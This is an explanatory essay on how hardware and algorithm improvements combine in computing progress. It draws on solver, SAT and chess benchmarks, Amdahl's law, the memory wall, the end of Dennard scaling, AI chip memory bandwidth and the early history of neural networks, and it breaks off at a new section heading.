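The new machine is 20 times as fast with either program, and the new program is 50 times as fast on either machine. Together they are 1,000 times as fast, because the new program needs fewer steps and the new machine takes less time per step.

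A slow component limits progress less when speed-ups multiply than when costs add up. In the earlier example, where the costs of two parts were added, the total became only about 27 times cheaper in twenty years. If the improvements in the two parts had multiplied, it would have become about 2,900 times cheaper. A slow factor reduces the gain but doesn't cap it, because the fast factor would carry on as before even if the slow one stopped improving. When speed-ups multiply, someone who extrapolated only the fast factor would predict too little progress, whereas according to the bottleneck argument they would predict too much.

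### Linear programming since 1988

A linear program finds the best amounts of many things at once, such as how much of each product a factory should make, within limits on materials and labour. It is called linear because doubling an amount doubles its cost and the resources it uses. The first one, in 1947, had 77 amounts to choose and nine limits, and took 120 person-days to solve by hand.

*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes a test of successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver that Bixby helped create. Each version solved a production planning problem with 1,584,000 variables and 401,640 constraints on the same type of Pentium 4 processor. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59 seconds, about 43,500 times as fast as the first. According to Bixby, the algorithm was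 still the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, so the gain came from better ways of carrying it out.

The mathematician Martin Grötschel made this example famous. A 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, which brianpeiris quotes in *Algorithms Rule Performance*, credits him with observing that the model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about a minute in 2003. insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011) reports that he split this 43 million-fold improvement into a factor of 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms. The 82 years must be an estimate. It is almost exactly 1,000 times Bixby's measured time of 29.8 days, so it appears to be that time scaled up for the slower machines of 1988.

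Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought Grötschel had very likely chosen this model because its speed-up was so large. Bixby's own study of many linear programs, covering 1987 to 2001, supports this suspicion. It found roughly a thousandfold gain from machines and another thousandfold from algorithms, which together would still cut a year of computation to half a minute.

### How to count problems that the old program never finishes

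Many plans need whole numbers, since a company can't send out half a truck. A problem in which some amounts must be whole is a mixed-integer program. Solvers usually attack it by branch and bound:

1. Solve the problem as if fractions were allowed.
2. If an amount that should be whole comes out as 3.5, split the problem into one branch where it is at most 3 and another where it is at least 4.
3. Solve each branch. Drop any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number answer so far, and split the others again.

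The number of branches can grow very quickly, so a method that eliminates them early may save far more time than a faster chip. On 1,852 real problems, Bixby found that the 2007 version of CPLEX was 29,530 times as fast as the 1991 version. With later gains from Gurobi, another solver, the improvement since 1991 exceeded a millionfold by 2015. Bixby calculated that 2015 software on a 1991 computer would be about 400 times as fast as 1991 software on a 2015 computer.

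But another study of the same two CPLEX versions, by Andrea Lodi, found an average speed-up of only 68-fold. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) describes the study, which apparently used most of the same problems. The difference probably comes from the time limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. A direct comparison counts a problem that would have taken the 1991 version a century as if it took eight hours. Bixby instead multiplied the gains between successive versions, which are more likely to both finish within the limit. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby was also Gurobi's chief executive and had an incentive to show large gains, although it suggests that the time limit made the gains look smaller.

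Koch and colleagues dealt with this by reporting solved and unsolved problems separately. For each problem, they ran several solvers from about 2001 and several from about 2020 on the same modern computer, then compared the best result from each period. To measure the contribution of hardware, they also ran old software on a working Pentium III.

| | Hardware | Algorithms | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
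| Linear programs | 20 times | 9 times | 180 times |
| Mixed-integer programs | 20 times | 50 times | 1,000 times |

Algorithms therefore improved more slowly than hardware for linear programs and faster than hardware for mixed-integer programs. These averages cover only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in the newest mixed-integer collection, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved each of those 149 in less than two minutes.

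### When a missing algorithm makes the task impossible

More time would hardly have helped the old solvers, since extending the limit from two hours to 24 let them solve only 14 more problems. According to Koch and colleagues, a better algorithm typically first makes a mixed-integer problem solvable. Hardware and algorithms then both speed up the solution, and once the problem is easy, most further gains come from hardware. Most linear programs skip the first stage because the old solvers can also handle them, given enough time and memory.

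In some cases no amount of computing is enough without a better algorithm. In a small example from Bixby, the task is to maximize x + y + z, where z is 0, 2x + 2y is at most 1, and x and y are whole numbers, which may be negative. The sum x + y cannot exceed ½, so with whole numbers it cannot exceed 0. Plain branch and bound never proves this, because each time it rules out a fraction it finds another pair, such as 3 and −2½, that still adds up to ½. On a customer's problem with the same flaw, a solver examined 32 million branches over 1.4 days without getting any closer to an answer, and a computer a billion times faster would also have failed. In Bixby's example, a solver that first removes z can deduce that the sum must be a whole number, and it finishes at once.

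Here the algorithm is a required component, and success comes when the last component arrives. Other cases fall in between. A program that tries every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second. If chips doubled in speed every two years, they would need about 120 years to bring this down to a second, and two more years for each additional choice. An algorithm whose steps grow with the cube of the number of choices would need only a million steps. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) describes a real improvement of this kind. Arranging items so that a computer can look them up as quickly as possible once took exponential time, but in 1971 Donald Knuth found a method that takes cubic time, and other researchers found an even faster one the same year.

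The dispute over hardware forecasts was partly about which of these cases applies to human-level AI. If known methods would work given enough computing power, better algorithms would bring the date forward, but hardware progress could eventually produce human-level AI without them. If known methods would never work, the hardware trend can't be used to predict the date. Moravec's forecast fits the first case better, and Allen and Greaves's objection fits the second.

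### The time leap challenge

SAT solving provides the most complete two-by-two test. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and must either find values that make the formula true or show that none exist. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared new solvers on a 1999 computer with old solvers on a 2019 computer. Each of six solvers had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems, and the table gives the average number solved.

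| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Three solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. When Fichte and colleagues counted every problem that at least one of the three solvers had finished, the two combinations tied at 124. The test may understate what algorithms contributed, because the researchers avoided problems that the old solvers could not have solved at all.

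The new computer alone solved 27 more problems and the new software alone 41 more, but together they solved 138 more. Some of this extra gain is expected, since two speed-ups that multiply can bring many problems under the time limit at once. But the benefit of the new computer also varied greatly between programs, so a single hardware factor is only an average. A solver from 1996 solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while the winner of a 2019 competition went from 77 to 195. Fichte and colleagues suspect that some recent solvers are tuned so closely to modern computers that they run poorly on old ones.

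Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that use methods from different generations. The oldest program guesses a value, follows its consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. A later program also identifies which guesses caused the contradiction and records a rule against repeating them. It solved 31 problems on the old computer and 98 on the new one. Twenty years of better hardware did not help the oldest program until they added a step that simplifies the formula beforehand. With that step, it solved four problems on the old computer and 45 on the new one.

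### Modern chess programs at the speed of old computers

Chess programs have Elo ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. Kasparov was rated about 2,850 when Deep Blue beat him in 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked what hardware a modern program would have needed to match him. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading program of the late 2010s, could examine, and worked out which old computers could have examined that many in the time allowed.

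The first estimate was a home computer from 1994. A year after that estimate, Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* replaced general ratings of processor speed with measurements of Stockfish itself, and moved the date to 1997. Home computers running the programs of their own time reached that level only around 2006, so home hardware was good enough about nine years before the software. This is a small, measured case of hardware overhang. In 1997, IBM made up for weaker algorithms with 480 special-purpose chess chips, so the algorithms were a soft bottleneck that a rich company could overcome with hardware.

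In the same experiment, doubling the computing raised the program's rating less when it already had a lot of computing. Starting from 17.5 million positions per move, cutting the number 256-fold lowered the rating by 500 points, and a further 16-fold cut lowered it by another 900. Better algorithms also need a certain amount of computing to be useful, and Hippke found in 2020 that Stockfish's advantage over old programs shrank on the slowest machines. Leela Chess Zero, a program based on a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old computer.

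Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) tried the reverse test. A program from the 1990s lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, so the result did not show how far behind it was. In a more informative comparison, Stockfish 3 (2013) needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as Stockfish 13 (2021), while good home processors had become only eight times as fast. Depending on the rating list, hardware accounted for 30–50% of the improvement and algorithms for the rest. The games were very short, so the split might differ at tournament speed.

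### Algorithms that did not improve

Researchers may have noticed these problems because the programs for them were improving. Grace looked at a wider range of areas (SAT solving, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and machine learning) and estimated that algorithms typically contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. In simulations of magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, algorithms contributed a factor of ten million and hardware a factor of 1,000, but those figures come from a report arguing for more simulation funding. Grace warned that such examples are likely to be optimistic.

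Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid this selection by starting from 57 textbooks. They found 113 families of algorithms, each for one exact problem such as sorting a list, and traced their improvements through more than 1,100 research papers. About half the families had barely improved since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved enormously, usually because a new algorithm no longer took exponential time. How these gains compare with those from hardware depends on the size of the problem.

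| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Better algorithms help more on larger problems because they mostly slow the growth in the number of steps. Sorting a list of n items by comparing every item with every other takes n² steps, while a good sorting method takes about n × log₂n. The better method needs about 100 times fewer steps for 1,000 items, and over 30 million times fewer for a billion. These counts are theoretical, and a few of the methods that are best in theory are too cumbersome to use.

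The families that barely improved don't necessarily support the claim that software lags. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the problems in one such collection already have exact algorithms whose growth rate nobody can improve. Further speed on those problems has to come from hardware or from accepting approximate answers, which can save many orders of magnitude more. Memory is another weak point. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) surveyed more than 800 algorithms and found that memory needs had fallen much less than running times.

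Recent measurements suggest that matching the program to the machine has become a third source of speed, alongside faster hardware and better algorithms. *Minimal Absent Words Ten Years Later* (2026) tested programs that find short sequences missing from a genome on four laptops made between 2012 and 2023. Unchanged programs ran two to seven times as fast on the 2021 laptop as on the 2012 one, and better algorithms helped less than expected. On the largest genome that all the programs could handle, the fastest older program took 49 times as long as a new one written for the laptop's hardware.

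The same issue affects solvers. Most of their progress has come from examining fewer branches, while new chips mainly help programs that examine many at once. Koch and colleagues found that better algorithms and better hardware no longer reinforce each other as they once did. None of the leading solvers used graphics processors in 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that this is changing, and estimates the combined speed-up for mixed-integer programs since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

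### How far the results apply to AI

For well-defined problems, these studies contradict Lanier's claim that software fails to improve along with chips. But such problems are unusually easy to work on, because a developer of a chess program or a solver can tell within hours whether a change helped. Grace expects qualities that are easy to measure to improve faster than vaguer ones, and human-level AI covers many abilities that have no agreed score.

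The two-by-two test also counts improvements that faster machines helped people find as gains from algorithms. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of games that last about 30 seconds each. According to the speeds Hippke collected, a good home processor from 2021 examines about 560 times as many positions per second as one from 1999. A game of the same depth would have taken nearly five hours on the older processor. If chips had stopped improving in 1999, the developers could have tested far fewer ideas. This dependence of algorithms on hardware could also explain why Grace found that the two made similar contributions in several unrelated fields, which would otherwise be an odd coincidence. The test also understates the contribution of a new processor's extra cores, because an old program cannot use them.

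Averages also make progress look steadier than it was. Bixby reports little progress in linear programming between 2004 and 2015. Commercial solvers for mixed-integer programs relied on basic branch and bound from 1975 to 1998, although mathematicians had been publishing ways to improve on it since the 1950s. CPLEX then adopted many of these ideas at once. The best chess programs improved sharply in 2008 and hardly at all in the next five years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that gains in training neural networks are uneven too. Progress varies most on individual problems. In the SAT records that Grace collected, one formula that the best solver of 1994 could not solve in 50 minutes took a fifth of a second in 1996. Another was still unsolved in 2008, after fourteen years of progress.

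## Processors, memory and power inside the computer

In the tests of solvers and chess programs, the whole computer counted as one component with one speed. But a computer has a processor that does arithmetic, memory chips that hold the data, wires that carry data between them, and a cooling system that limits how much electricity they can use. Engineers have measured how fast these parts improve, and the rates differ widely, so the bottleneck argument should apply here if it applies anywhere.

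### Amdahl's law

Suppose a new machine speeds up a fraction p of a job by a factor s and leaves the rest as slow as before. If the job used to take one hour, it now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a part that takes up a share p of a job's running time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times as fast. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). For a one-hour job with p at 95%, making that part 10 times as fast speeds up the whole job 6.9 times. A hundredfold improvement gives 16.8 times and a thousandfold improvement 19.6 times. The limit is 20, because the other 5% of the job still takes three minutes.

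The paper usually cited for Amdahl's law, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), does not contain the formula. In it, the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl argued against colleagues who wanted to build computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in typical programs did housekeeping, such as managing data, and had to run one after another. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to reduce it by a factor of three. He concluded that parallel processors could make programs at most five to seven times as fast.

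The law is exact, but the fraction p depends on the job, and people with bigger computers usually give them bigger jobs. Suppose a program on 1,000 processors spends 5% of its time on sequential work and 95% on work that all the processors share. A single processor would take about 950 times as long (0.05 + 0.95 × 1,000). This speed-up is far above 20, the limit for a job that is 5% sequential on one processor, because the parallel work has grown with the machine while the sequential work has not. Neural networks benefit from this because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, work that is easy to divide among processors, and larger networks have larger tables.

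### The memory wall

Most of a program's data sits in main memory, which is made of DRAM chips. The processor keeps copies of some of it in a cache, a small, fast memory on its own chip. If the cache doesn't have the data the processor needs, the processor has to wait for main memory.

Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, calculated how this wait would grow. If h is the share of requests that the cache can answer, then

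average access time = h × cache time + (1 − h) × memory time

They assumed a nearly perfect cache that answers within one cycle of the processor's clock and fails only 1% of the time, when a program needs an item it has never used before. Each failure initially took four cycles. Processors were getting 80% faster each year and DRAM only 7%, so the number of cycles per failure would rise by about 68% a year.

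| Year | Cycles to reach main memory | Average cycles per access |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 2000 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 2005 | 726 | 8.3 |
| 2010 | 9,781 | 98.8 |

At least one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average access takes more than five cycles, memory speed alone determines how long a program runs, and a faster processor does not help. Wulf and McKee estimated that programs would reach this point around 2004, but added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts that computers would stop improving.

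Engineers were already working on the problem. In 1996 the chip designer Richard Sites wrote that processors could run code faster than anyone could supply them with instructions and data, and that the real design work had moved to memory (quoted in Kruger 2008). Caches grew from kilobytes to megabytes and gained second and third levels. According to HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008), this was the development Wulf and McKee had failed to allow for. Designers also added prefetching, in which the processor predicts what a program will need and requests it early. Wulf and McKee had dismissed prefetching because they assumed that memory was already delivering data as fast as it could.

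*The Memory Wall Fallacy* identifies the assumption of a fixed 1% failure rate as the main flaw in the memory wall argument. A program uses each item for the first time only once, so if it then reuses that item thousands of times, first uses become a much smaller share of its requests. Programs that keep moving through new data benefit less, and memory did limit their speed.

The calculation also assumed that processors would keep getting faster at the same rate, but their speed gains slowed sharply after 2004 because of limits on electrical power, not memory. As a result, part of the predicted memory problem never appeared. In 2010 a typical processor ran at about three billion cycles a second and waited 60 to 100 nanoseconds for DRAM, or 200 to 300 cycles instead of the predicted figure of nearly 10,000.

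### Why smaller transistors stopped saving power

For three decades, engineers could make transistors smaller, faster and more numerous without making chips hotter. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) gave the rule in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. If every dimension of a transistor and the voltage across it shrink by a factor κ, the transistor switches κ times as fast. Its power use and area both fall to 1/κ² of their original values, so the power used per square millimetre stays the same. They confirmed the rule for voltage and current by building a transistor at one fifth of the usual size.

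A typical generation of chips had a κ of about 1.4. The table compares what happens when the voltage falls along with the dimensions and when it stays fixed.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | 2 times | 2 times |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Energy per switch | divided by 2.7 | divided by 1.4 |
| Power used by the same area | unchanged | 2 times |

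The energy per switch depends on the square of the voltage, so limiting power use as transistors shrank relied on lowering the voltage each time. Leakage eventually got in the way. A transistor that is switched off holds electrons back with an energy barrier, whose height engineers express as the threshold voltage. Electrons have a range of energies that depends on temperature, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), leakage rises about tenfold each time the threshold falls by 100 millivolts. Lowering it from the traditional 800 millivolts to 400 therefore increases leakage 10,000-fold. This was acceptable at first because so little current had been leaking. By the early 2000s, leakage was using a noticeable share of a chip's power, and engineers almost stopped lowering the threshold. The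 supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so it stopped falling as well, at around one volt.

A second limit appeared at about the same time. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that current also leaked through the insulating layer inside each transistor once that layer was less than about seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers solved this by switching to insulators such as hafnium oxide, which can be thicker for the same electrical effect. The new insulator could not remove the first limit, which comes from the temperature of the electrons. Chilling the chip would help, but for most computers the refrigeration costs more than it saves.

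Dennard and colleagues had themselves reported in 1974 that this leakage "fails to scale", so engineers knew about the eventual bottleneck for thirty years while it made almost no difference.

### Many cores, then accelerators

Designers had made the power problem worse by dividing each instruction into smaller steps, which let them raise clock speeds faster than transistors improved. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that clock speeds had roughly doubled with each generation and that power per unit of area had risen 30-fold. By the early 2000s, chips were approaching 130 watts, the most that air cooling could handle.

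Clock speeds then stalled. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares two Intel desktop processors from 2004 and 2014. The later one had eleven times as many transistors and used less power, but its clock was only slightly faster. An earlier forecast had put desktop and server processors at around 30 gigahertz by 2010, but the 2014 chip reached 4.4.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Several slow cores use less power than one fast one. The National Research Council reports, from data on Intel's designs, that a processor's power use rises roughly as performance^1.73. Two cores at half speed therefore use about 60% (2 × 0.5^1.73) of the power of one core at full speed, and they do the same total work if the program can be divided between them. Amdahl had argued against this parallel approach, and his law now determined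 which programs benefited from it.

Adding cores got around the power limit only briefly, because each new generation still doubled the number of transistors without halving the energy each one used. Horowitz and colleagues had pointed out that specialised hardware can save time and energy by avoiding the overhead of a general-purpose design. A general processor uses much of its energy to fetch and decode instructions. An accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), applies one instruction to many numbers at once, so more of the energy goes into arithmetic.

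Power was therefore a soft bottleneck for work that programmers could divide into many similar pieces, but much closer to a hard one for programs that had to run one step at a time.

### Arithmetic and bandwidth in AI chips

Accelerators do arithmetic so quickly that supplying them with data has become the difficulty again. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured hardware trends over twenty years, including trends in bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry each second.

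| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic of server hardware | 3.0 times | 60,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 100 times |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | 30 times |

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Part of the growth in arithmetic speed came from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which also take less bandwidth to move.

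Chipmakers have worked hard to improve memory since then. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed next to the processor, with thousands of short connections between the two. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold from NVIDIA's A100 (2020) to its B200, which came into wide use in 2025. The table adds Rubin, the company's 2026 chip, using NVIDIA's current specifications.

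| | A100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 312 | about 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes per second | 2 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Operations per byte | 156 | about 275 | 208 |

Memory has recently been catching up with processors in 16-bit arithmetic, but the gap is still widening in the 4-bit arithmetic that AI developers increasingly use. NVIDIA reports that 4-bit arithmetic for training became 3.5 times as fast from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, to Rubin. Memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 2.4, and the bandwidth of the links between GPUs by a factor of about 1.7.

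Both bandwidth figures are lower than NVIDIA had planned. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported the change at the end of October. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, NVIDIA cut memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 trillion bytes a second and link bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 trillion, but left the arithmetic targets unchanged. So the slow-improving parts were also the ones that missed their targets. Memory chips are also in short supply, and NVIDIA is reportedly testing versions of a later chip with less memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

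NVIDIA's Rubin chip does 33 trillion operations a second on individual 64-bit numbers, down from 40 trillion on Blackwell. NVIDIA says the scientific programs that use this arithmetic spend their time waiting for data, so more arithmetic units would sit idle. The company has an obvious interest in justifying the lower figure, but its reasoning follows from Amdahl's law.

### Generating one token at a time

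A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. It uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition.

Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, all used for every token and stored as 8-bit numbers of one byte each. On one Rubin chip, which does 17.5 thousand trillion 8-bit operations a second, a single token takes:

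- reading: 100 billion bytes ÷ 19.2 trillion bytes per second = 5.2 milliseconds
- arithmetic: 200 billion operations ÷ 17.5 thousand trillion operations per second = 0.011 milliseconds

Reading data from memory takes over 450 times as long as the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The model runs at about 190 tokens a second. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double that speed, while doubling the speed of the arithmetic units would save almost no time.

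Gholami and colleagues measured this effect on an Intel server processor by comparing GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time, with BERT-Base, an earlier model that processes a whole passage at once. The two need about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to fetch far more data. Training a model and reading a user's prompt are more like BERT's task, since the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for many tokens. Memory bandwidth therefore limits those steps much less than it limits generating text.

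### Moving less data

The simplest software remedy is to store each parameter in fewer bits. With 4-bit parameters, the chip in the example reads half as many bytes and produces tokens nearly twice as fast. Gholami and colleagues report that running a trained model with 4-bit parameters barely reduces its accuracy, but that going below 4 bits is much harder.

Another remedy is batching, in which the chip generates the next token for many conversations at once. It reads each parameter once and uses it for every conversation. But the chip also has to store and read notes on the earlier text of each conversation, and conversations usually can't share these. Suppose the notes take one billion bytes (1 GB) per conversation. Rubin has 288 GB of memory, so after loading the model it has room for 188 conversations.

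Changing the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, can shrink these notes. A standard model stores separate notes for each of its many parallel attention "heads". With grouped-query attention, several heads share one set. If eight heads share each set, the notes take an eighth of the space, and 1,504 conversations fit.

| | Reading | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, all conversations |
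|---|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation | 5.3 ms | 0.01 ms | 190 |
| 188 conversations, full notes | 15 ms | 2.1 ms | 12,500 |
| 1,504 conversations, shared notes | 15 ms | 17 ms | 87,500 |

These are ideal figures that leave out the arithmetic of attention itself, and real chips fall short of them. But they show how far software can move a bottleneck. In the last row, the same chip running a model of the same size is limited by arithmetic instead of bandwidth. Total output has risen about 460-fold, but each user gets a slower reply, at 58 tokens a second instead of 190.

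Attention also compares every token with every earlier one, which for long texts can produce an enormous table of intermediate results. FlashAttention, a method introduced in 2022, works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's own fast memory, so it never has to write the whole table to main memory. During training it even recalculates some results rather than storing them, and still finishes sooner. Gholami and colleagues describe a more general version of this trade, in which a training program stores only some of its intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. This can cut the memory needed for those results up to fivefold while adding 20% more arithmetic. Wulf and McKee asked in 1995 whether there were new ways to trade computation for storage. Such trades become more worthwhile as arithmetic gets faster relative to memory.

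Some hardware designers avoid external memory. Groq's chips keep data in memory on the processor itself, which supplies about 80 trillion bytes a second but holds only hundreds of megabytes. If each chip held 500 megabytes, the model in the example would need 200 chips. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer, with tens of gigabytes of on-chip memory and even more bandwidth. These designs suit customers who will pay for fast replies. In March 2026 NVIDIA added a Groq accelerator to its Rubin range, which suggests that even NVIDIA, the maker of the leading general-purpose design, saw limits to HBM.

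### Predictions that chip progress would end

Amdahl's 1967 paper opens with a complaint about "prophets" who had been saying for over a decade that the single processor had reached its limits. Amdahl replied that designers had overcome each earlier obstacle and would probably continue to do so. He was right for almost forty years. Wulf and McKee recalled that people had predicted for thirty years that computers would soon stop getting faster, and that every prediction had failed because of some unstated assumption. One forecast derived a maximum speed for computers from the speed of light, on the assumption that they would always consist of separate components. Integrated circuits put the components on one chip, which shortened the distance signals had to travel.

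The semiconductor industry's roadmap has been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Its 1999 edition warned of a "red brick wall", a set of problems without known solutions that could stop transistors from shrinking by 2005. Engineers overcame these problems, partly with the new insulators. But the 2005 edition projected that clock speeds would rise by about 17% a year until 2022, even though they had already stalled. The 2007 edition cut this to 8%, which was also too high.

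Moore's law, usually put at one doubling every two years, has held up better than its critics expected. Intel's 2004 desktop processor had 125 million transistors and Rubin has 336 billion, about 2,700 times as many, or one doubling every 1.9 years. The comparison is generous, since Rubin consists of two very large pieces of silicon and costs vastly more than a desktop processor. The slowdown is clearer in energy efficiency. The number of calculations a computer could do with a given amount of energy used to double about every 1.6 years, but after 2000 it took about 2.6 years to double, which reduced the gain over a decade from about 80-fold to 14-fold.

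Forecasters who identified a particular slow component were often right that it would hold back performance. Memory access lagged, and voltage stopped falling. They went wrong when they assumed that designers would keep building the same kind of machine around that component and that programmers would keep writing the same programs for it. For AI, both assumptions failed, because neural networks could use the parallel hardware that the power limit had encouraged. Programs that have to run one step at a time could not benefit in this way. Before 2004 their speed rose a hundredfold in about ten years, according to the National Research Council, but the 2009 industry roadmap projected that clock speeds would at most double each decade.

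## Neural networks and the wait for hardware and data

Researchers had the main methods for training neural networks decades before they had suitable parallel chips. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, and learns by adjusting the weights. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed one of the first neural networks, warned in 1958 that as connections multiply, the burden on an ordinary computer "soon becomes excessive". By the time researchers returned to the idea in the late 2000s, computers had become about ten million times faster, according to *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021).

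| Year | What became available |
|---|---|
| 1986 | A widely read paper on backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to find how each weight should change |
| 1989 | A convolutional network trained by backpropagation, which applies the same small detectors all over an image |
| 2009 | Training on GPUs, up to 70 times as fast as on an ordinary dual-core processor |
| 2009 | ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that grew to over 15 million |
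| 2012 | AlexNet, a convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin |
| 2017 | The transformer, the design behind today's language models |

### From postcodes to photographs

Yann LeCun's 1989 network read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had about 1,000 neurons and learned from 7,291 tiny grey images, but Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, finds that the paper describing it otherwise "reads remarkably modern". AlexNet used the same basic design and training algorithm 23 years later. It had 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, and learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper). In the 2012 contest, the right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.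 Training took five to six days on two graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each.

That training run took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A 1980s AI researcher's workstation, running a million instructions a second, would have needed about 15,000 years to complete it. So LeCun could not have trained AlexNet in 1989, however good his ideas were.

Computing power does not explain the whole delay, though. In 1997 ASCI Red, a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, performed a trillion operations a second on a standard test. At that speed, training AlexNet would take about five days. A government laboratory could in principle have trained it fifteen years earlier, but it would not have had enough labelled photographs. Labelled collections held only tens of thousands of images until shortly before ImageNet, whose creators found pictures on the web and paid people online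 to label them.

ASCI Red also cost tens of millions of dollars, and researchers seldom find a working design at the first attempt. Krizhevsky and colleagues tried removing layers, changing the units and splitting the network between the cards in different ways, and many of these trials meant training another network. They needed computing cheap enough to use on designs that might fail. The last components to arrive for image recognition were cheap parallel computing and a large labelled dataset, which both became available around 2009.

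Few people had identified hardware or data as the obstacle. Most computer vision researchers thought they had to design a vision system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. A leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design one. Others blamed backpropagation, which had given disappointing results in networks with many layers. The reviewers' view resembles Allen and Greaves's premise that software requires a prior theory of cognition, and it proved wrong in the same way.

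### The wrong kind of computer

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the kind of hardware on sale held neural networks back as much as its speed did. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors were built to run varied instructions in sequence, which suited neural networks badly. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

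Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks needed massive parallelism. But most of the special AI machines that companies built in that decade favoured logic programming, and the neural-network chips of the 1990s had too few buyers to pay for repeated redesigns. The chips that worked came from the video game industry, which had developed them to draw better graphics. This differs from Rosenberg's and Hughes's histories, in which engineers see what is holding them back and work on it.

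If Hooker is right, the slowest component is hard to identify even while it is limiting progress, because a good method looks bad on unsuitable hardware. A forecaster in the 1990s would reasonably have concluded from the results that the algorithms were at fault. The same could be happening now. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for conventional networks. Hooker admits that nobody can easily tell whether such an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, which also makes the argument hard to test.

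### The bitter lesson

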